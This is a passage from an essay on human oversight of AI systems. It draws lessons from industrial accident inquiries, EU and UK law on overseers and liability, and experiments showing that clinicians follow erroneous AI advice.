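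The reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, blamed the operators for cutting the flow. President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, agreed that the incident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps alone. However, in its 1979 report, the commission attributed their mistake to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. The operators all held federal licences, but the simulator they had trained on had not been programmed to reproduce this kind of accident.

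The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had also received a warning. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there cut the emergency flow too. One of the company's engineers then urged it to send clearer instructions to the plants that used its reactors, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

The operators at Three Mile Island lacked adequate information and competence. Whether they also lacked time is less clear. The first minutes were chaotic, but the relief valve stayed open for well over two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived had a backup valve closed. A pipe leading from the relief valve was hot throughout, which was a clue that the valve was open, but the operators discounted it because the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe was always hot.

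On 23 March 2005, a faulty level reading led operators at BP's Texas City refinery to overfill a distillation tower about 170 feet tall. During startup, they pumped liquid in for about three hours while almost none came out. The level instrument covered only the bottom few feet of the tower, and it read about eight feet and falling when the true level was about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed. Liquid eventually spilled out of a vent and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

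BP's interim report, two months later, stressed that supervisors and operators had not followed the start-up procedure, and the company announced it would discipline staff. They had indeed broken the procedure, which called for a much lower level than the one they used, and they had continued after an alarm that did work sounded during the night.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, an independent federal agency, looked further in its 2007 report. It found that operators had departed from the procedure in most earlier start-ups too, because a low level could damage a furnace, and that managers had let this continue. The operator at the control panel was running three units alone and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. His supervisor had left during the morning for a family emergency, and nobody with the right experience had taken over. The control system showed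 the flows into and out of the tower on different screens and didn't calculate the difference.

The operators at Texas City lacked information they needed. After a month without a day off, they also lacked competence, if that includes being rested enough to use what they knew. They are harder to excuse completely than the operators at Longford, because the figures for the two flows were available to compare. But the same kind of missing comparison misled Alhazmi's AI model, and fatigue played no part in the model's error.

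### A shutdown button that added power

The Chernobyl inquiry is unusual because the same body examined the accident twice and changed its conclusions. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Soviet plant were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level, and to raise it they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. At the end of the test they pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

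That summer, Soviet officials told an international meeting that the operators had caused the disaster by breaking a series of rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, largely accepted this account in its first report. In 1987 a Soviet court gave ten-year labour camp sentences to the plant's director, its chief engineer and the deputy chief engineer who had directed the test.

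INSAG's second report, INSAG-7, appeared in 1992, after Soviet specialists had released more information. It gave much more weight to the design. In this type of reactor, boiling in the cooling water could increase the power, which made the reactor unstable at low power. The control rods also had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to move in, the graphite displaced water and briefly added to the reaction at the bottom of the core. INSAG-7 concluded that this effect was probably a decisive factor, though nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

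The designers had known about the rods since tests at another plant in 1983, but the operators did not. The operators broke a rule about how many rods, or their equivalent, must stay in the core, but their instructions had not explained that the shutdown system might fail to work safely below that number. They seem to have thought the rule was about distributing the power evenly. The control room also had no convenient, up-to-date display of the number. As with the instruction in Longford's Red Book, the operators had a vital rule without an explanation of the reason for it.

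Some of the other supposed violations turned out not to be violations. For example, INSAG's first report had said that operators were forbidden to run the reactor for long below a certain power, but INSAG-7 found that no such rule had existed. INSAG-7 still judged some of the operators' actions to be very unwise, particularly continuing the test in conditions that nobody had analysed.

The operators at Chernobyl lacked the information and competence they needed, and once the surge began they had no time to act. They did have the authority to use the stop button, and it was connected, but pressing it with the reactor in that state probably made the accident worse. An overseer's power to stop a system is of little use unless somebody has checked what stopping it will do.

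### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open, so the vessel filled with liquid. The operators tried for about five hours to keep the unit running, but they ran out of time. Liquid reached a pipe in the flare system that could not withstand it, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Few people were about that day, and none of the 26 people injured was seriously hurt.

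In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds and many times the rate EEMUA's guide recommends after a major upset. Neither operator seems to have been publicly blamed as Ward was, but someone could easily have argued that they missed the warnings, since the alarms that mattered were among the 275.

HSE's 1997 report criticised the refinery's management, equipment and control systems rather than the operators. The refinery had classed most of its alarms as high priority, which made the label useless. The displays lacked an overview of the process, which would have shown that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. HSE also called for clear guidance on when to shut a unit down, and for training under realistic stress.

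By the end the operators had too little time, and earlier they had lacked information because of the valve and the displays. They had the power to shut the unit down during those five hours. But each new problem looked fixable, and without an overview they had little reason to decide that they had lost control.

### Operators who could have paid attention

The operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had no such excuse. In March 1987, after a tip-off, the NRC found that control-room staff had for months been sleeping or otherwise neglecting their duties, especially on the night shift. Some had played video games or thrown paper balls at each other. Those involved included licensed operators, senior operators and shift supervisors. The NRC ordered the plant to shut, and it stayed shut for about two years. In 1988 the agency proposed fining the owner, Philadelphia Electric,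 $1.25 million, and more than 30 operators between $500 and $1,000 each.

These operators met all four conditions. Their licences gave them the authority to run the reactor and shut it down, and their working instruments gave them information. They had plenty of time on a quiet night, and they had shown their competence in examinations on that plant. They needed only to watch the panels, and they knew this was their job.

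The main argument for excusing the operators is that they were bored and tired. Sterz and colleagues argue that some monitoring jobs are so dull that nobody could stay attentive, and watching a reactor run steadily at four in the morning may be close to that. A person who nods off once, after fighting it, might deserve sympathy. Someone who plays video games is much harder to excuse, as is a whole crew that lets a colleague sleep. The crew could have woken each other, taken turns or told the company that the shift pattern was unworkable.

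The company was at fault as well. The NRC said plant managers knew or should have known what was going on and had not dealt with it. The operators were still to blame, because they too could have done better.

No accident happened at Peach Bottom, so no injury or reactor damage influenced the NRC's judgement when it punished the operators for how they had behaved.

### Why inquiries can mislead

Most inquiries start with a disaster and work backwards, and people are bad at ignoring what they know about the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more predictable than the others did, and they did not notice that knowing it had influenced them. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient died.

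People usually cite hindsight as a reason for leniency towards operators, but it distorts judgements of managers too. The Longford commissioners went too far when they wrote that it was "inconceivable" that a hazard study of the plant would have missed the factors that led to the explosion. According to the Victorian Coroner, the people who carried out a narrower study in 1997 noticed that cold liquid could spill into the oil stream but dismissed this as not significant. A full study would probably have done better, because it would have covered low temperatures and loss of flow directly.

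Inquiries also have to choose among causes. Hopkins, who gave expert evidence at Longford, counts something as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. By that test the operators' errors were causes, and so were the missing study, the departure of the engineers, weak regulation and market pressure to cut costs. He identifies three ways people at the inquiry chose which to call *the* cause.

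Some parties picked the cause that suited their interests. Esso, for example, blamed only the operators. The workers' lawyers blamed only Esso, as did the insurance industry, which hoped to recover some of its losses, and the state government, whose own regulation was open to criticism. Others picked a cause they had some power to change. Victoria's main union body focused on regulation because it could lobby ministers but couldn't manage Esso. The commissioners picked the causes that created legal liability, because the government had asked them whether Esso had broken the law. The law required employers to train their workers, so the commissioners called the lack of training and procedures the "real causes" and everything else a contributing factor.

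This makes Longford weaker as independent support for the four conditions. The Commission put knowledge first partly because the law did. If its terms of reference had included individual carelessness, it might have written more about Ward and the alarm he apparently ignored.

Inquiries may also favour organisational causes more generally. Clarke reports in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* that the Commission reviewed earlier inquiries into disasters such as Piper Alpha and Flixborough. About 80% of those inquiries' findings concerned management systems, although they had spent about 80% of their time on the technical cause. This may be because bad management causes most disasters, but it may also be because commissions have to make recommendations, and it is easier to recommend better training than more alert operators.

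The most serious weakness is that inquiries examine only failures. UKOPA's *Inspection of Competence Management Systems at COMAH Establishments* (2025) lists Longford and Texas City among accidents to which a lack of competence contributed. Such a list can't show how much a lack of competence raises the risk, because it leaves out plants that had badly trained operators but no accident. Operators at Longford had often run the plant with alarms active and nothing had happened, and most start-ups at Texas City had broken the procedure without killing anyone. Measuring the risk would require knowing how common these conditions are at plants that have no accidents, and inquiries don't collect that information.

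### What the cases support

The table gives a rough judgement of each case. "Partial" means that the condition was weak or that the evidence is mixed.

| Case | Authority | Information | Time | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longford, 1998 | Met | Partial | Met | Failed |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Met | Failed | Partial | Failed |
| Texas City, 2005 | Met | Failed | Met | Partial |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Partial | Failed | Failed | Failed |
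| Milford Haven, 1994 | Met | Failed | Failed | Partial |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Met | Met | Met | Met |

These six cases show that a qualified person with a working stop button can't always prevent an accident. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed and those at Longford had completed their training, but even with the power to shut down the equipment, they were not in a position to prevent the accidents. Six famous cases are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly, and someone else might fill in a few of the table's cells differently.

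The evidence is stronger where an inquiry can compare people who faced the same situation. At Longford, one fitter saw the same ice as everyone else and fled, and the obvious difference is that the Navy had taught him what it meant. The crew at the Davis-Besse plant made the same early mistake as the crew at Three Mile Island. If competent people keep making the same mistake in the same position, the individual is unlikely to be the main problem. This reasoning doesn't depend much on hindsight, or on which cause matters legally.

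Asking whether anybody in the operators' place would have failed too is a limited test of blame, because everyone may do something they could have avoided. Dozens of operators at Peach Bottom were inattentive, but they could have put the games away. The staff at Longford, however hard they tried, could not have acted on a danger they had never understood. Blame depends on whether a person was able to do better, and the number of people who failed is only a clue to that.

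An investigator could use such comparisons after an accident with an AI system, and do so better than the Longford commissioners did. Suppose the solvent plant's shift supervisor approved five changes that together overfilled a vessel. The investigator could include the same five proposals in a simulator exercise like the one in the licence test and give it to other trained supervisors, without telling them which proposals had led to the accident. If most of them rejected the changes, the plant's supervisor would bear some of the blame. If most approved the changes too, the investigator should investigate the people who designed her job.

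## Laws that assign the oversight of AI to people

A law can require the companies that build and use an AI system to give its overseer what the job needs before anything goes wrong, whereas an investigator can look at who designed the job only afterward. The EU's AI Act comes close to covering the four conditions, but it does not mention time.

### What the AI Act gives an overseer

The Act divides oversight duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Article 14, in the current version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Developers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight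 to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Amendments in 2026 did not change that sentence, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

| Condition | Developer (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) | What neither article requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Enable the overseer to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state | Choose someone with the necessary authority | Protection from punishment for using it |
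| Information | Enable her to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output | Provide the necessary support | Independent evidence for checking a particular output |
| Time | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | A minimum time per decision, or a maximum workload |
| Competence | Enable her to remain aware of automation bias | Choose someone with the necessary competence and training | A test, or practice to keep her skills up |

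A lawyer could argue that the Act implies a right to enough time, because the supervisor's ninety seconds are too few for effective oversight and extra minutes could count as "necessary support". The argument is good, but a company can't use it to work out how many minutes to allow. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the developer's oversight measures.

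The developer could determine how much time the supervisor gets, because deployers must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions said that each proposal takes twenty minutes to check, the solvent company could not lawfully give its supervisor ninety seconds. But developers have a commercial reason to leave the checking time out of the instructions, since few customers want an AI system that can make only three proposals an hour.

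The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have each verified it. Police, border and asylum authorities may be exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law. Even for these systems, the Act doesn't specify how long a verification should take.

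The Act's fines for breaching these duties fall on companies and can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act doesn't make the overseer liable for a bad outcome, but it also doesn't stop her employer from disciplining her or a prosecutor from charging her under another law. EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the Act, so they don't cover an overseer who only rejects a proposal.

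### Which systems the Act covers, and when

Neither article binds anyone yet. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Systems already on the market by the cut-off date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

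These rules may never apply to the solvent plant's system. Annex III includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in chemical production. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow this further, to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. The guidelines also suggest considering whether a backup system could prevent the harm. An automatic valve might therefore keep an AI system out of the high-risk class, which fits the nuclear practice of relying on the design before a person.

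An AI system can also qualify as high-risk through Annex I of the EU AI Act. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) that an AI system can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its purpose is something else. One example is a system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, where a failure could produce carbon monoxide. The rule applies only to products that need an independent safety assessment, such as some pressure equipment. An AI system that changes setpoints looks similar to the gas example, but if a company adds it to its own control network, it may not be part of any such product.

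If the solvent company also used AI to rank job applicants, that system would almost certainly be high-risk. The recruiter who reviewed its rankings would have better legal support than the supervisor, even though a bad ranking can't physically injure anyone.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the Commission's draft as saying that a company can't escape the rules by adding a human reviewer who cannot overturn the output. The draft's general rule is broader, because it classifies a system by its intended purpose. Human involvement doesn't change that purpose, so even a reviewer who could overturn every output would not take the system out of the high-risk class.

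Human involvement can help a developer show that a system is exempt because it performs only a minor task, such as sorting applications by school grade. The European Commission would not extend this exemption to a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case. Another exemption covers software that compares finished human decisions with past ones. With this software, a person may revise the decision only after "proper" review, which the Commission's draft describes as meaningful and comprehensive.

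The draft isn't binding and covers only which systems are high-risk. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on what developers and deployers of those systems must do. Until those appear, companies have little official help in deciding what effective oversight requires.

### Meaningful human involvement

Data protection law gives companies a stronger reason to add a reviewer. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only in limited cases, such as when the person explicitly consents. Article 22 doesn't apply if a human takes part in the decision.

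Guidance issued by European data protection authorities in 2018 says that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated. These requirements don't include enough time for the review, although a person can hardly consider all the relevant data without it.

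Courts have also examined how much people actually contribute to decisions that are formally theirs. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was not much more than symbolic, in part because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency, SCHUFA, could itself be making an automated decision when it produced a score, if a lender drew strongly on that score in deciding whether to lend. Article 22 could therefore apply to the score even if a bank employee made the final decision on the loan.

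Britain has since taken a different approach with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can define the phrase further, and the Act requires companies to consider how far profiling produced the decision. It permits most solely automated decisions and keeps tight restrictions mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Companies that make solely automated decisions must let people obtain human intervention and contest the result.

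This weakens the incentive to put a token reviewer on every decision. A company can automate its ordinary decisions openly and employ someone to hear challenges. That person sees fewer cases and can spend longer on each. But many people who receive a wrong decision never challenge it, often because they have no way of knowing it was wrong.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach and do, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, especially those that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. It also advises them to make requests for approval easy to understand, to teach the people who give approval how agents commonly fail, and to audit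 regularly whether the oversight works.

With the last piece of advice, the framework is closer to nuclear practice than the AI Act's text is. Choosing which actions need approval also leaves more time for each review. If the solvent company's system made 40 proposals an hour, the supervisor might review only the five with the largest possible consequences. Someone would still have to watch the other 35 for dangerous combinations like the one in Alhazmi's experiment.

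The framework has no penalties and doesn't limit the number of approvals per hour, so a company that only wanted to look responsible could adopt its vocabulary without changing its practices.

### Laws that put the burden on organisations

Other laws determine which organisation should pay for a harm or be held responsible for it. These laws change what a company gains by naming a person to oversee its AI.

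California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which would be one way to exploit a responsibility gap.

The law leaves other defences in place, including evidence that another person was at fault, so it may encourage some defendants to look for a person to blame. Suppose the burned technician worked in California. He would usually have to claim workers' compensation from his employer instead of suing it, but he could sue the AI system's developer. The developer couldn't blame the AI system, but it could blame the supervisor who approved the changes, or the company that gave her ninety seconds, and a jury would decide how much of the fault was theirs. An employer gains less by blaming its own supervisor, because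 employers are normally liable for their staff's negligence at work.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products whether or not they were careless. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to Bauer, it also creates duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that help injured people prove their case. One of these presumptions applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the injured person must first show that a defect or causal link is likely. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, leaves out this condition and describes a court as having to presume that the AI caused the harm unless the developer can show otherwise.

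Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the injured person. If the setpoint system was defective, the technician could recover the full amount from its developer even if the supervisor had been careless. The developer might then try to recover part of the money from her employer under national law.

A developer could still use the supervisor to argue that the product had no defect. Courts judge a product partly by its instructions, and the instructions might say that a qualified person must check every proposal. But courts also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A developer that knows its customers approve forty proposals an hour would have trouble arguing that it expected careful checks.

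The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest, because it protects the person. It creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone in the driving seat of a car that the government has authorised to drive itself. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge generally can't be guilty of an offence arising from the way it drives. Instead, a company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the driving. The user-in-charge keeps duties unrelated to driving, such as having insurance. The government has aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

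The car may signal the person to take over. The Act requires the authorisation rules to ensure that the person has enough time to prepare, and that the car copes safely if nobody responds. So the driver of a self-driving car has a legal claim to preparation time, which the AI Act doesn't expressly give an overseer. The immunity normally ends when the period for taking over ends, and the person is then responsible as an ordinary driver.

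This works because the person and the car take turns, so nobody has to supervise the car while it drives itself. The solvent plant supervisor's work is not divided this way. People who use driver-assistance systems are in a similar position to the supervisor, because the Act gives no immunity to a driver who has to keep watching the road. A manufacturer therefore has some reason to call its system "assistance" and leave the responsibility with the driver. The Act partly counters this by making it an offence to market such a system in a way that could confuse drivers into thinking it drives itself.

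### Whether naming an overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that rules requiring oversight can do harm even when agencies obey them. Green examined 41 policies from around the world and claims that people are often unable to do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Green also claims that the policies still reassure the public, so governments can adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who was supposed to be watching.

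Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice to use one and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. A private chemical company wouldn't normally need the public's approval for its software, but Green's demand for evidence is close to what the NRC asks for before a safety case may rely on an operator.

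The lawyer Htin makes a similar criticism of private companies. A regulator who gives people a task they cannot reliably do is in effect ordering them to break the law. Htin applies the American judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Some medical AI systems detect patterns in scans that no doctor can see. The burden of checking such a result is practically infinite, so a doctor who doesn't check it isn't negligent under the formula. Htin therefore wants the law to require deployers to design the job around human abilities, and developers to show that their systems are robust.

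At the solvent plant in the earlier example, an automatic cut-off reduced overfilling from about once in 100 years to about once in 10,000. If each overfilling costs €10 million in injuries and damage, the expected cost falls from €100,000 a year to €1,000. Under the formula, a company that could fit and maintain the cut-off for less than €99,000 a year would fairly clearly be negligent not to, however careful or careless its supervisor was. The calculation doesn't show whether she was negligent too.

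Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a named person gives people affected by a decision someone to appeal to. A rejected job applicant, for example, can explain to a recruiter that a two-year gap in her employment was due to illness, and a recruiter with the authority to do so can put her back on the list of candidates. Even where the GDPR permits an automated decision, it usually gives the person affected the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

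This reply is strongest for hearing appeals, which is a different job from the one Green criticises. Green's overseer has to find the errors among many mostly correct decisions. A person who hears appeals looks at one decision that somebody has challenged, and the applicant supplies information that the system never had. People may be reasonably good at hearing appeals even though they are bad at the overseer's job. But at the solvent plant, nobody can appeal before the vessel overfills. The technician can demand an explanation only afterwards, which would not protect him from being burned.

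An appeal also requires evidence about how the system reached its decision. The AI Act will give many people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a high-risk decision about them, and Article 26 will require deployers to keep any of the system's logs that they control for at least six months. But the company that has to explain a decision often lacks the records it needs, according to *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* by Piernot and Ana Jankov. Companies often record what went into an AI service and what came out, but not the model version, the documents it retrieved or the settings that shaped the result. A recruiter who wants to help an applicant might therefore be unable to find out why the system ranked her so low.

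Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is an unreliable safeguard but argues that the usual remedy, a better relationship between one person and one machine, is too narrow. Professionals develop their judgement with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. Banks worries that confident AI outputs will discourage professionals from asking each other for advice. On this view, leaving one supervisor alone with a screen at night is poor design, however good the screen is. The AI Act's reference to "necessary support" could cover an engineer she can call, but it doesn't require one. Sterz and colleagues also note that research includes cases in which people identified machine errors, so Green's criticism is better read as a demand for evidence than as proof that oversight always fails.

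### Staking money on real oversight

If outsiders can't see whether a company's oversight is real, the company might convince them by promising to pay a large penalty when it fails. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, published a mathematical model of such promises in September 2026. The model covers penalties that a company accepts in a contract and doesn't set a limit on how heavily to punish an individual overseer.

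A firm might use AI to write expert reports and tell clients that a human expert can step in when the AI gets something wrong. Clients can't tell whether the expert still has the skill to do so. A firm without a capable expert will fail more often, so promising a large payment for each failure would cost it more. If only firms with capable experts can afford that promise, clients can use it to tell the firms apart, which economists call separation.

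The promise has to meet three conditions:

1. It must be large enough to compensate the client on average. If a report is worth €100,000 and clients can prove only half of all failures, the firm must promise at least €200,000.
2. The firm must be able to pay it, from its own money or from insurance.
3. A court must be willing to enforce it.

The first condition is harder to meet when the AI that checks a report shares an underlying model with the AI that wrote it, because both may miss the same errors. If clients can prove 85% of failures, the promise must be about 1.18 times the report's value. If a third of those failures are missed because of the shared model, the promise must be about 1.76 times the report's value.

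The third condition is the main subject of the model. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2015, English courts have refused to enforce a penalty for breach of contract if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the other party. Bauer supposes that courts might accept a client's interest in keeping human experts capable, but only where large promises really do allow clients to tell good firms from bad ones. That depends on how much people expect courts to enforce, so the reasoning is circular. Bauer writes it as:

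*next m = 1 + λF(m)*

Here *m* is the multiple of the actual loss that people expect courts to enforce, *F(m)* is the share of cases in which a promise of that size would separate the firms, and *λ* is the most that courts would add to plain compensation. In Bauer's figures for England, *λ* is 3.

If people expect only plain compensation, *m* is 1. No promise of that size can separate firms, because clients can never be certain of proving a failure, so *F(m)* is zero and *m* stays at 1. If people expect courts to enforce four times the loss, the promise works in every case and *m* stays at 4. Expectations above a tipping point of 1.77 rise towards 4, and expectations below it fall back to 1.

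A loss of insurance can push a market below its tipping point. Insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In one of Bauer's simulations, the amount firms could pay suddenly dropped to 1.5 times the value of a contract. After three periods, expectations had fallen below the tipping point. They then continued to 1 and stayed there even after the insurance returned. When the exclusion lasted only one period, expectations recovered.

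Bauer checked the core of the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each logical step, so any weakness is likely to be in the assumptions. The model assumes that firms always write the largest promise the law might allow, and that courts either enforce it in full or reduce it to plain compensation. It also assumes that a firm either maintains its human experts or abandons them, with nothing in between. Bauer based the figures on legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from market data.

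The most doubtful assumption is that a court would recognise the interest only if the promise distinguished some firms from others. Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised such an interest. Judges rarely have evidence about a whole market, and might simply ask whether the client had a good reason to want a human expert. If they did, the circularity would disappear, and the tipping point might too.

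The second condition still shows why personal penalties are a poor way to guarantee oversight. A shift supervisor with €20,000 in savings can't cover a €10 million loss at a plant. Threatening her with a larger fine wouldn't give her the level missing from her screen, and it might lead her to reject every proposal, including the ones the plant needs.

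## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules depends on the claim that people often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people a task and a machine's advice, making sure that some of the advice is wrong, and counting how often people follow the wrong advice.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias produces two kinds of error: following wrong advice (an error of commission) and missing a problem that the machine didn't flag (an error of omission). The shift supervisor makes the first kind if she approves a harmful setpoint change, and the second if she overlooks a rising level because the AI system didn't flag it.

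### Experts who follow wrong advice

Some of the clearest evidence comes from radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly.

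Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. False markings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the difference between the groups is large.

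Wrong advice can lead people to make more errors than they would with no advice. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below its level without AI. An older meta-analysis, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that faulty decision-support software raised the chance of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

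The problem also arises with advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label. The supervisor might therefore have approved the same five changes if a respected engineer had proposed them, although she could then have asked the engineer questions.

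The evidence on programmers is less direct. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) notes that their work is shifting from writing code to evaluating it, and that they tend to avoid close reading when finishing the task is the priority. But programmers can at least run a program to see whether it works before releasing it, while the supervisor can't test a setpoint change before making it on the running plant.

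### Training and warnings

AI errors can mislead even people who have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

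The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped. But it wasn't enough, and 20 hours of training is more than many employers would provide.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial didn't test the general score and the traffic light separately.

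The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, because it showed physicians where to look. Someone who knows only that the AI is sometimes wrong must either check everything or guess. A supervisor with a light on each proposal could spend her twenty minutes on the red ones. But she would then depend on the light, and would be unlikely to catch an error that all three models missed.

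### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

The supervisor's paragraph of reasons is supposed to help her judge each proposal. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this idea on 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from text and images. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

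| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often they gave the AI's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column shows that radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning gave its wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, though the comparison is rough because the AI got different cases wrong in different formats. The reasoning did improve radiologists' overall accuracy, even in an analysis that adjusted for how often the AI was right. But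 the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Some of the benefit may have come from the AI being right more often, or from radiologists believing it more readily when it was right.

According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians became less accurate when Jabbour and colleagues gave them recommendations from a deliberately biased AI, and visual explanations did not remove this harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that physicians were more likely to agree with a language model's diagnoses when it explained them, even though the explanations contained errors.

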